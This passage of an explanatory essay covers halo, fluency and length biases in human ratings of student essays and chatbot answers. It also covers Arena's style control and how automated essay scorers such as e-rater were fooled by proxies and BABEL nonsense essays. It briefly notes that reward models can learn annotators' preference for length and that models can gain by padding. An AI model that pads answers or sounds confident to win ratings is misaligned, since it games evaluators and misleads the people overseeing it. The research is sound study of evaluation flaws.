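These results are good evidence of illusory halo, but they come from a handful of essays. Trüb and colleagues used 34 unaltered stories by sixth-grade pupils. Each of 200 trainee teachers rated four stories on nine criteria, and the researchers tried to predict every rating from the scores that two trained experts had given for all nine. A trainee's rating of punctuation, for example, should depend on the experts' score for punctuation and on nothing else. The table shows some of the weights, in standard deviations of the trainees' rating for each standard deviation of the experts' score:

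| Trainees' rating of | Experts' score for the same quality | Experts' score for vocabulary | Experts' score for spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Spelling | 0.39 | 0.26 | (same quality) |
| Level of detail | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Complexity of grammar | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Correctness of grammar | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The trainees' ratings of grammatical correctness correlated at 0.50 with the experts'. But once the calculation included the other qualities, the experts' score for correctness had no statistically significant effect. The trainees seem to have judged grammar largely by spelling and vocabulary.

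Some of these weights may be too high, because the experts' scores contain errors too. Suppose trainees judge grammar without any halo, and their ratings correlate at 0.6 with true grammar quality. Suppose also that true grammar and vocabulary quality correlate at 0.7, and that the experts measure vocabulary perfectly but grammar with a reliability of 0.8. Vocabulary would still get a weight of about 0.14, because it carries information about grammar that is missing from the experts' grammar score. But grammar itself would get a weight of 0.45, so expert error of this size can't explain why its actual weight was only 0.10.

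Good content can also produce a halo. Trüb and colleagues cite a 2025 study of argumentative essays, by Lohmann and colleagues, in which better content raised scores for language.

### Fluency bias in a single score

A halo effect requires at least two ratings, since an impression has to spread from one to another. Most preference data records only which answer an annotator chose, so there is no second rating to distort. Polished prose can still win the comparison. Fluency bias is extra credit for text that reads easily or sounds expert, beyond what its content earns. For a single overall score, it looks like this:

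score = content + (w + f) × fluency

In this section, w is the credit that fluency deserves under the definition of quality in use, and f is the credit it gets but doesn't deserve. We can measure w + f by making a text more fluent without changing its content, then comparing its ratings before and after. To find f, we also have to decide how large w should be.

Handwriting is an easy way to test for a halo effect, because it deserves no credit in a score for the quality of a composition. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) describes an experiment that James published in 1927. Teachers scored four average compositions by high school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later they scored the same compositions with the handwriting reversed. The neater versions scored 9 points higher.

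In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation*, Klein had 53 teachers mark compositions that impartial experts had given 80%. The compositions varied in legibility, writing tool and decoration such as colour or underlining, and these features had a cumulative effect on the teachers' marks.

Fluency bias persists when raters choose between texts, as does undeserved credit for length. A British experiment tested this with scripts from a 2007 school chemistry exam. The researcher corrected the spelling, grammar and punctuation of the longer answers in ten of the scripts, without changing anything that might affect their marks. Volunteers then copied out the original and corrected versions of each script in the same handwriting.

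Six senior examiners ranked the scripts in sets of four, without seeing any marks. Each examiner ranked both versions of every script at different times, but did not know there were two versions. The corrections raised a script's position by the equivalent of 1.1 marks out of 60, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 2.4, so the true effect could be zero. Other scripts rose by the equivalent of 2.1 marks when they contained wrong answers instead of blanks, although neither earns any marks.

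The examiners were evidently very good judges of chemistry, since their rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with the scripts' original marks. The corrections were also slight, so we would expect only a small fluency bias. Annotators who know less about a subject, or see larger differences in polish, could have a much larger one.

### What happened with a rubric

A rubric that lists each quality separately might be expected to limit both errors. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested this with two essays on economic globalisation that they had written themselves. One was well written but discussed the subject only broadly, did not properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part and used suitable sources, but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and sentence structure. University students,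 many of them also teachers, marked one of the essays without a rubric and then with one. Their average scores with the rubric were:

| Criterion and maximum score | Polished essay, incomplete answer | Complete answer with 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and clarity (25) | 16.55 | 13.52 |
| Synthesis of argument (25) | 17.86 | 15.43 |
| Understanding of globalisation (25) | 18.15 | 16.05 |
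| Support and citation of sources (15) | 8.65 | 9.29 |
| Writing mechanics (10) | 7.00 | 4.47 |
| Total (100) | 68.21 | 58.77 |

The polished essay led by 9.4 points, and writing mechanics accounted for only 2.5 of them. Another 4.5 came from synthesis and understanding, on which Rezaei and Lovorn had expected it to score low. It also received 8.65 points for support and citations, although it had no citations. Some raters may have given those points for "support", since the criterion covered both, but the essay still scored almost as well as one with proper sources.

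Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that mechanics strongly influenced the raters. But their comparison can't isolate that influence, because the two essays differed in content as well as mechanics. Raters may have preferred the polished essay's content. To rule this out, they would have needed to correct the 20 errors in the complete answer and have other raters mark the corrected version.

The two groups of students also disagreed about which essay was better. With the rubric, education students gave the polished essay 68.0 and the complete answer 58.5, while business students gave them 58.4 and 59.2. Without the rubric, the business students had preferred the complete answer by about five points. Raters also agreed less with one another when they used the rubric, as the standard deviation of scores rose in all four groups, from about 10 points to 15 in most of them.

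The exact figures need some caution. The table's averages for the polished essay come from 287 ratings, but the groups who marked it had only 156 members, and at least one rater gave a citation score of 22 out of 15. The raters also weren't trained to use the rubric. The study is reasonable evidence that a rubric alone doesn't make untrained raters judge content separately from style, but it isn't good evidence of how many points good style is worth.

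Telling raters to ignore the quality of the prose may not stop it from affecting their scores. Rezaei and Lovorn cite a 1966 study by Scannell and Marshall in which essays with spelling, grammar and punctuation errors often scored lower even when graders were told to mark only the content.

### Reading easily and sounding expert

Being easy to read and sounding expert are different qualities in a text. Long words, for example, may impress readers but also slow them down. In experiments Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006, needlessly long words lowered readers' ratings of a text and of its author's intelligence. But better vocabulary raised ratings in Vögelin's experiments, so difficult words probably help only when they suit what the writer is saying.

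Typed essays are another case where easier reading doesn't mean a higher score. Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, found a slight advantage for handwritten essays over word-processed ones, as earlier studies had. Graham and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Arnold and others that suggests why. Raters in that study preferred scoring handwritten essays, even though they found them harder to read. They gave those writers the benefit of the doubt when a passage was unclear and expected typed essays to be more polished.

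A developer who wants to measure fluency bias has to say which feature of the text they are testing. A readability formula would score simple words higher, while an annotator might give more credit to technical ones.

### Confident answers from language models

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for halo and fluency bias in ratings of language models. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering "how to" questions. In the first part of the study, one group of crowdworkers checked answers for ten types of error, such as irrelevance, repetition and false statements. A different group rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5.

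As an attention check, some pairs included an answer that the same model had written for a different request, such as a summary of an unrelated news article in place of a product description. Crowdworkers rated these answers lower more than 97% of the time and correctly marked them as irrelevant. But they also marked them more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory.

Neither of those errors depends on the request. A news summary is equally accurate whichever question it is paired with, and crowdworkers had instructions to judge facts "regardless of what the request said". Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decided an answer was bad and then saw more errors in it. This is a halo effect, and true halo is an unlikely explanation because the mismatched answers came from the same models. Despite the instructions, some crowdworkers may instead have called an answer incorrect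 because it didn't answer the question.

The researchers also estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while false statements and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. People may care more about truth than these estimates suggest. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and a noisy measure of errors makes their effect look smaller. People who rated overall quality may also have missed false statements that the error checkers noticed.

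In the second part, hidden instructions changed the models' style. One told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another told it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Two more asked for simple or complex language. The researchers collected 1,500 answers and checked 300 of them for errors themselves, to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with factual errors were:

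| Tone the model was told to use | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The two groups' figures differed by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones. Crowdworkers' reports of answers that misrepresented the request followed the same pattern.

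The researchers' own figures are rough because they come from only 300 answers spread over five styles. Their percentages correspond to about 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.12). There is stronger evidence that crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more. The crowdworkers missed about 17 percentage points more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, with a standard error of roughly 8.

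Each instruction made the model write a new answer, so the experiment did not hold content fixed. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could presumably recognise an assertive answer when they checked it. A cleaner test would take one answer and add or remove phrases such as "I think" and "probably", so that every version made the same claims.

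Even without any instruction about tone, crowdworkers reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. The instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little reason to do so thoroughly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, check each answer for seven types of error and give overall scores. Many had to guess whether a statement was true, and a confident tone may have influenced their guesses.

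A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive the answers were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and ratings of complexity had one of 0.53. Because different people supplied the two sets of ratings, the correlation can't come from one person's impression spreading from one scale to the other. But people may think an answer is better because it sounds confident, or think it sounds confident because it is good, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which.

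Complex language had a less consistent effect. It slightly raised overall ratings, but crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers.

Question order also affected the overall scores, which were more closely related to specific errors when crowdworkers checked for those errors first. An overall score therefore depends partly on what annotators were thinking about just before giving it.

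The models in this study, such as Llama 2 and Falcon 40B, are far weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages probably don't apply to current chatbots. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be harder for a crowdworker to find. If so, annotators would have even less evidence besides tone to judge by. Specialists with time to check the answers would probably rely less on tone.

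### When good prose deserves credit

Good prose is part of good writing, so its effect on a score is not a bias when the score is meant to include prose quality, as ACT's score for language use is.

Poor prose can also hide content. The chemistry examiners mostly agreed that the quality of a candidate's English shouldn't affect their judgement, but they pointed out that poor English can prevent a candidate from communicating knowledge. If the reader can't work out what a sentence means, a low score for content may be fair. Trüb and colleagues suggest that teachers ask a pupil to read such a text aloud, so that they can judge its content separately from its spelling. This reasoning doesn't apply to errors that leave the meaning clear, such as a misspelt word that everyone recognises.

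A rater could also defend using style as evidence about content. Rezaei and Lovorn acknowledge that students who write well usually know more about their subject, and that they deliberately reversed this relationship in the essays they used. Suppose fluency and content quality have a correlation of 0.5. A rater without time to examine the content would then be right to expect half a standard deviation more quality for each standard deviation of fluency. Fluency deserves less weight as the rater becomes able to check more of the content.

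This argument fails when fluency and accuracy aren't related in the way the rater expects. Language models can write fluent prose about things they have got wrong. If fluency and accuracy are unrelated in a set of chatbot answers, a rater who still infers one from the other will rate accuracy half a standard deviation too high for each standard deviation of fluency. Confidence is a useful sign of accuracy in people who are confident only with good reason, but the models in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues were confident because a hidden instruction told them to be.

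The objection doesn't apply to some ratings. Good prose can't make a false statement true or add a citation to an essay that has none. A rater who marks the same false claim as correct in an assertive answer and incorrect in a hesitant one has made a mistake, whatever the developer thinks about style.

Overall preferences are the hardest case, because annotators have to weigh prose against everything else. Suppose they choose a polished answer with a small error over a plain one that is correct. They may have missed the error, or noticed it and decided that the clearer explanation was still more useful. To find out, a developer could write the answer in plain and polished prose, each with and without the error, and ask separate groups of annotators to find any mistakes in the four versions. If annotators find the error less often in the polished version, the polish makes it harder to notice.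 If they find it equally often and still prefer the polished answer, the developer has to decide whether good prose should outweigh a small error.

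## Length: when more words earn more credit than they deserve

Length is easier to study than good prose because anyone can count words. In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw counted them in 2,820 essays from 2005, the year the SAT, an American college admissions test, added a 25-minute essay. Word count had a correlation of 0.62 with the essay's score and explained 39% of the variation in scores. That correlation is typical, since most of the earlier studies Powers reviewed in *Wordiness* (2005) had found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70.

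These correlations alone don't show length bias, which is extra credit for length that adds nothing of value. Even a rater who ignored length would give longer essays higher scores on average, because able writers tend to produce more text in a fixed time and developing an argument takes some space.

To find out how much of the correlation between length and scores is bias, researchers can compare essays by equally able writers, make the same text longer or shorter, or see what happens when writers have more time.

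### Comparing equally able writers

*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 English essays that upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland had 30 minutes to write. Trained raters scored the essays from 0 to 5. The researchers estimated each student's English proficiency from school grades, reading and listening tests, and the student's own view of their writing.

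More proficient students wrote longer essays, but the correlation was only 0.36. Among equally proficient students, an essay that was 82 words longer (one standard deviation) scored about 0.3 of a point higher. Proficiency and background explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. The study's regression weights imply a rise of only about 15 percentage points, so the 24-point rise is probably partly due to how the statistical model estimated proficiency.

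Some of this effect could appear without any bias, because grades and reading tests only partly measure writing ability. Suppose raters ignore length, and true writing ability correlates at 0.85 with scores, 0.5 with length and 0.7 with measured proficiency. In a regression that includes measured proficiency, length would still get a weight of 0.25, because it reflects some ability that the other measures miss. The weight in the study was 0.41, so this could account for a good part of it, though probably not all.

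The SAT data allow another check, because the students also answered multiple-choice questions about writing. Since one essay is an imperfect measure of skill, we might expect that if raters ignored length, students who wrote more would do slightly better on these questions than others with the same essay score. The correlations that Kobrin and colleagues published imply that they did very slightly worse (a partial correlation of about −0.06). A modest length bias would explain this. Luck with the topic would also explain it, if students who happened to have a lot to say wrote longer and better essays than usual.

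### Making the same text longer or shorter

Kobrin and colleagues recommended a more direct test, in which researchers would write essays that share a topic and examples but differ in length, and ordinary raters would score them. The chemistry experiment described earlier, in which examiners ranked scripts higher when they had wrong answers instead of blanks, came close to this.

The SAT essays offer a similar clue, because students with large handwriting fill more paper with the same number of words. After adjusting for word count, essays that reached the second page scored an average of 7.2 on a scale from 2 to 12, and the others scored 6.5. Raters may have judged length by eye and given credit for it. But the adjustment assumes that an extra word adds the same amount to any essay's score. If very short essays lose more for each missing word, that would explain part of the 0.7-point gap.

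Fleckenstein and colleagues also ran an experiment with 84 trainee teachers. They picked short, medium and long essays to which the expert raters had given the same scores, and each trainee rated nine of them. If trainees and experts treated length in the same way, the averages in each row of this table would be about equal:

| Experts' score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
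| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees gave the longer essays lower scores, especially when the essays were weak. This was surprising because two earlier studies had found that teachers gave longer texts higher grades. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that language teachers may see writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and a longer text usually has more of them.

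But the experts' scores may also be biased. If the experts add half a point for length, a long essay they score 2 deserves only 1.5, and a trainee who ignores length will give it 1.5. The trainees would then seem biased against length when they had no bias.

Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that untrained teachers would be less biased than experts, and conclude that length deserves at least some of the credit experts give it. The experts' training is weak grounds for that conclusion. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which length and score correlated slightly more strongly among experienced raters than among novices. They also say that training on five-paragraph essays had taught the experts to value length. The experiment is good evidence that the two groups treat length differently, but it can't show which group is right.

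### Giving writers more time

Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, argues that length matters so much mainly because students have to write quickly about something they may never have considered. The chapter compares how much of the variation in scores length explains under different conditions:

| Time allowed | Variation in scores that length explains |
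|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% |
| 1 hour | about 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |
| No time limit, at most 1,250 words | 1.7% |

The figures come from different tests, including SAT research, essays at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a psychology course. The students, topics and raters all differed, so time may not be the main reason for the decline. Students probably also knew more about the subject when they wrote for a course, and Perelman notes that length seems to matter less when people write about something they know.

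A word limit can also weaken the correlation without changing how raters treat length. If the correlation were 0.62, as on the SAT, and a limit cut the spread of essay lengths to a quarter of what it was, length would explain about 4% of the variation in scores instead of 38%, even if raters still gave every extra word the same credit.

More time also removes one cause of the correlation that is unrelated to rater bias. When everybody can write as much as they want, fast writers no longer produce the longest essays. The decline would therefore occur if raters had no length bias, and it could also occur if they had a constant one. A better test would randomly assign students different time limits for the same topic, then have the same raters score all the essays.

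Perelman had made a stronger claim about the SAT in 2005. He told a reporter that if you graded the essays by length without reading them, "you'd be right over 90 percent of the time". Kobrin and colleagues point out that he based this claim on a small number of essays used to train raters. Training essays are usually clear examples of each score, so length may predict their scores unusually well. In the larger sample, a formula based only on word count would predict about 29% of scores exactly and 73% within one point.

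### Why long essays are harder to score

A long essay gives a rater more to weigh, and its good and bad passages may merit different scores. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* cites a 2016 study in which length and variety of vocabulary explained 25% of the variation in how easy essays were to score. Raters were more accurate on shorter essays and on those with more varied vocabulary. Leacock and colleagues also found that raters agreed less about longer answers.

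These findings concern the size of errors, not their direction. But a rater who has lost track of a long argument may assume from its length that the writer had a lot to say, and a second reader may assume the same.

### How people judge longer answers from chatbots

A chatbot can write a thousand words almost as easily as a hundred, so length is much weaker evidence of its ability than of a student's in a timed exam. But a longer answer may still be more complete, so researchers have the same problem of telling whether raters are rewarding the added content or the length itself.

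In OpenAI's 2020 research on summarisation, the models trained with human feedback wrote longer summaries, which could have explained why people preferred them. When the researchers controlled for length, the models' advantage over human-written reference summaries shrank by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time.

More recent data come from people using chatbots for their own purposes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes shows users two answers from different models. Users can prefer either one, or call both good or both bad. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With such a large gap, the shorter answer may well have left out something important.

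A blogger, ascl1u, analyzed a broader set of 140,000 comparisons that LMArena (2025) had released from its public website, trying to predict people's choices using only stylistic features such as word count, bold text and bullet points. Word count was by far the best predictor, but all the features together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

Even an effect this small can change a ranking, because a preference for length that raters share doesn't average out over thousands of votes and consistently favors whichever model writes the most.

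### How style control works

Visitors to Arena (first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which ran the site, introduced "style control", a way to rank the models while adjusting for length and formatting.

The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each model's strength from the votes. Style control adds the difference in length between the two answers, in this form:

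(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

If A's answer has 20 tokens and B's has 40, this gives −0.33. If they have 500 and 520, it gives −0.02, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. The next step is to rescale the result so that one unit is one standard deviation. If z is the rescaled difference, the model becomes

P(A wins) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + γz )

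Here σ is the logistic function and γ is the credit that voters give for length. The regression estimates γ and the models' strengths together. It can separate them because the same two models are compared on many prompts, and either may give the longer answer. If each model tends to win more often when its answer is longer, γ will be positive.

LMSYS controlled for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages in the same way as length. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while lists had 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. If models A and B are equally strong but A's answers are one standard deviation longer, A will win 56% of the votes. A would therefore place higher in the ordinary ranking, but the two would tie in the controlled ranking, which adjusts for the extra wins due to length.

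The controls changed some models' ranks a great deal:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to fifteenth place when LMSYS controlled for length alone. The drop in rank can exaggerate the change in score, because many models had similar scores and several shared sixth place.

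Claude 3 Opus rose much further when LMSYS controlled for formatting than when it controlled for length, although length had the largest coefficient. One reason is that a model's rank depends both on how much voters care about each style feature and on how the model's style differs from its rivals'. Formatting can also stand in for length, since longer answers tend to contain more lists. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added length to the regression.

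Scale's ranking uses a similar method. Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Both models often wrote long answers.

The leading models are now so close that an effect of this size could easily reorder them. On Arena's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so one standard deviation of extra length added about 43 points in 2024. In the creative writing ranking published on 22 November (Arena, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1,525 points, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,521, and the model in fifteenth place was 43 points behind the leader. But voters may now value length more or less than in 2024, and if the leading models all write answers of similar length, it would give none of them much of an advantage.

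Arena still publishes ratings with and without style control for text, images, search and documents. In 2025 it also tested a version of style control that included emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounded.

### What style control can't separate

A ranking with style control estimates which model voters would prefer if both answers had the same length and formatting. This isn't the same as removing length bias, because people's choices alone can't separate the quality that comes with length from the undeserved credit for it. The coefficient γ contains both, so the control also removes credit that longer answers deserve.

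LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where one model explains its steps, which makes its answer longer and may also make it better. If voters prefer the answer for its reasoning, the regression will still attribute part of that preference to length. LMSYS therefore describes its analysis as observational and says it hopes to run randomised trials.

Scale's results show that a coefficient can mislead. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, although waiting doesn't improve an answer. Scale suggests that people may associate a long wait with careful thought, but also that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the result. Unmeasured differences could also explain a preference for longer answers.

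Voters may also value length differently across tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search ranking returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A single length coefficient would average over such differences, so it could penalise a detailed research answer too much and a rambling reply to a simple question too little.

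Adding terms to the regression works better when the feature clearly has nothing to do with quality. In May 2026 Arena found that voters in one type of comparison favoured the answer on the left. It added a term for this, since an answer's position doesn't affect its quality.

### Useful words and padding

To separate useful length from padding, researchers need to examine the content of the extra words. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) used a computer program to find "shell language" in GRE essays. This is stock wording that could introduce or connect arguments on almost any topic, such as a sentence announcing that the writer will now consider several important reasons. By measuring it separately, researchers can ask whether an essay scored well because it had more content or more shell language.

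Shell language isn't always padding, since a phrase that introduces a new argument can help the reader follow it. An experiment would show more clearly what raters reward. Take the earlier question about which years are leap years, and suppose a short answer says that every fourth year is one, except most century years. One longer version restates the question and repeats the rule. Another uses the same number of extra words to explain that century years divisible by 400, such as 2000, are leap years. Separate groups of raters might give these invented scores:

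| Answer | Words | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 5.0 |
| Short, with padding | 80 | 5.4 |
| Short, with the rule for century years | 80 | 6.0 |

The padding earns 0.4 of a point although it tells the reader nothing new, so the length bias is 0.4. The useful explanation earns a full point, but 0.4 of that may come from the extra words alone, which would leave 0.6 for the information.

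Suppose an analyst sees equal numbers of the two longer answers and knows only their lengths and ratings. The extra 40 words appear to add 0.7 of a point on average. If the analyst subtracts 0.7 from every long answer, the padded one falls to 4.7, below the short answer, although it contains the same information. The useful one falls to 5.3, only 0.3 above the short answer instead of the 0.6 it deserves.

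Giving answers equal credit at any length would stop models from gaining by padding, but it would also remove the reward for including an exception or a warning that the user needs. Any length penalty in training has this problem, but developers need some such safeguard because reward models can learn annotators' preference for longer answers.

The right length also depends on the task. Fleckenstein and colleagues note that readers expect an email to be concise, while an argumentative essay needs room to develop its points. Even on the SAT, one 220-word essay scored 11 out of 12, while the average essay had 290 words and scored about 7. A rater would also have been wrong to give that essay extra credit for being short, unless the task had asked for brevity.

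## How essay-scoring programs learned proxies and were fooled

Researchers have built essay-scoring programs since the 1960s. These programs usually learn from human scores, so they can pick up raters' preference for longer essays along with their better judgements. Critics have found that a program can match human scores closely without applying the rubric, because it measures features that tend to accompany good writing, and that a writer can supply those features without writing well.

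### Page's proxies

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, built the first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade. Page called the qualities that a human reader cares about, such as apt word choice, "trins", because they are intrinsic to the writing. Computers couldn't measure a trin, so Page had them measure a "prox", or approximation, that correlates with it. For apt word choice, the prox was the proportion of the essay's words that weren't on a list of common words. Other proxes were average word length and the number of semicolons.

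To turn these proxies into a score, Page took essays that people had graded, measured the proxies in each one and used linear regression to find the weights in

predicted score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a proxy and each w is its weight. Regression sets the weights so that the predictions are as close as possible to the human scores. Open Oregon's *Robo-Grader* reports that Page used thirty variables and that the predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores in each of two sets of essays. The predictions therefore explained about half of the variation in human scores.

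The rubric affects the weights only through the human scores. A proxy gets a large weight if it predicts those scores well, whether it is part of good writing, a habit of good writers or something that raters mistakenly reward. Education Week (1995) gave length as an example of a proxy when it described a later version of the program, which researchers tuned on 1,014 essays from a teacher-licensing exam. Page told the paper that "the proxes do a good job, and we're getting closer".

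A feature can predict scores well and still be a bad thing to reward. Suppose the use of uncommon words correlates at 0.5 with human scores, and a program measures nothing else. It will add half a standard deviation to the score for each standard deviation of uncommon words. That is the best available prediction for people who use whatever words come to mind. But a candidate who memorises enough uncommon words to move up by two standard deviations gains a full standard deviation in score without writing any better. The correlation existed because able writers tend to have large vocabularies, and a memorised list has no such connection with ability.

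### What e-rater measures

Later programs measured more features in much the same way. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes e-rater, the program ETS uses for exams such as the GRE and TOEFL. The 2014 version counted errors of grammar, usage and mechanics. It also measured organisation, development, sentence variety, word length and rarity, and the correct use of prepositions and common word combinations. The 2016 version added coherence, overall grammaticality and, for one task, the use of source material. Linear regression combines the features into a score, with separate weights for each task.

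A feature's name can suggest more than the program measures. In the National Education Policy Center's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, the former teacher Peter Greene says that ETS's e-rater gives credit for the number and length of "discourse elements", which is ETS's term for paragraphs. The number of paragraphs multiplied by their average length is the length of the essay, so rewarding both amounts to rewarding longer essays.

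ETS (2013) lists abilities of human raters, such as connecting a text with what they already know and judging it by its content. None of e-rater's features checks whether an essay's claims are true. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 study by Ramineni and Williamson in which e-rater seemed to penalise language errors less than human raters did, gave too much credit for organisation and development, and occasionally gave too little for content. A person and a program can therefore give an essay the same mark for different reasons.

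### The Hewlett competition

In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a competition to predict the scores people had given to thousands of school essays. In a related study, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine scoring programs, most of them commercial, and concluded that the programs could produce scores similar to human raters' scores.

Perelman, who had earlier claimed that length predicted SAT essay scores, argued in 2014 that the study's own data showed the programs gave far too much weight to length. He said state-of-the-art programs largely counted words. The competition also tested less essay writing than its name suggested. *LLM Judges as Raters*, which reuses the data, treats only four of the sets as essay tasks because the others asked for short responses to source texts.

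The programs' scores would have followed length more closely than the human scores did even if every weight had been right. For a linear regression that includes length among its features,

correlation of program's scores with length = correlation of human scores with length / R

where R is the correlation between the program's scores and the human ones. On the SAT, length had a correlation of 0.62 with human scores. If a program predicted those scores with an R of 0.8, its own scores would have a correlation of 0.78 with length. Length would then explain 60% of the variation in the program's scores, compared with 38% for the human raters.

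A program's scores can be more closely linked to essay length than human scores are, because human scores also depend on things the program can't predict, such as the soundness of an argument or a rater's momentary inattention. The program's scores leave these out, so length accounts for a larger share of their variation. The stronger link therefore doesn't prove that the program has the wrong weights. But the omission still matters to a candidate whose sound argument earns no credit because no feature captures it.

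Cahill and colleagues give developers' general reply to complaints about length. They say that scoring models often pick up the natural link between length and good writing in timed exams, but that a long essay shouldn't get a high score if it is incoherent and full of errors. The link is real among people who are trying to write a good essay, but we can't infer from it what happens when someone tries to get a high score by other means.

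The competition also asked only for predictions of human scores, so a program that reproduced any length bias in those scores was doing what the organisers asked. Perelman notes that advocates of automated scoring first justified their programs by how closely they matched human scores, but that this justification proved insufficient.

### Experts try to trick e-rater

Well before the competition, ETS had tested e-rater on essays written to fool it. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and computing to write essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers then scored the same essays.

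According to NCTE, an American association of English teachers, the readers' scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater's scores were within one point of the readers' only 65% of the time. The specialists found it easier to push e-rater's scores too high than too low. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs or used key phrases from the question received the top score of 6 from e-rater but very low scores from people. Varied sentences, linking phrases and sophisticated vocabulary also fooled the program.

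The specialists wrote these essays to cause disagreement, so the 65% doesn't describe e-rater's accuracy on ordinary essays. It does show that a good agreement figure guarantees little once writers change their behaviour. ETS concluded that e-rater could fail if it were the only scoring method in a high-stakes exam. In a later summary, Powers and colleagues (2014) say that newer versions flag essays of this kind.

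Some tricks have little effect on scores. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Bejar and others replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. In another 2014 study, Higgins and Heilman tested three of the best programs from a follow-up competition on scoring short answers by making answers longer, reusing words from the question and adding academic vocabulary. Some of these simple changes had significant effects, but some programs were much easier to fool than others, and it wasn't possible to tell from their designs alone which would be the most vulnerable.

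### The BABEL generator

In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman recalls that defenders of automated scoring used to say that expert writers could fool the programs but students couldn't. He therefore decided to use a writer less intelligent than any student, and in 2014 he and three collaborators released BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long, rare words. One of its sentences is "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

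Perelman says that ETS would no longer give him access to e-rater unless it could review his findings before publication. He used ETS's practice website for the GRE instead, where e-rater scores essays on the exam's six-point scale. His page lists the scores of 38 BABEL essays, and no essay scored below 4. Sorted by length, the results are:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
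|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–896 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 910–998 | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 |

All of these essays are nonsense, so more substance can't explain why the longer ones scored higher. Another essay, of 1,071 words, received a zero and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

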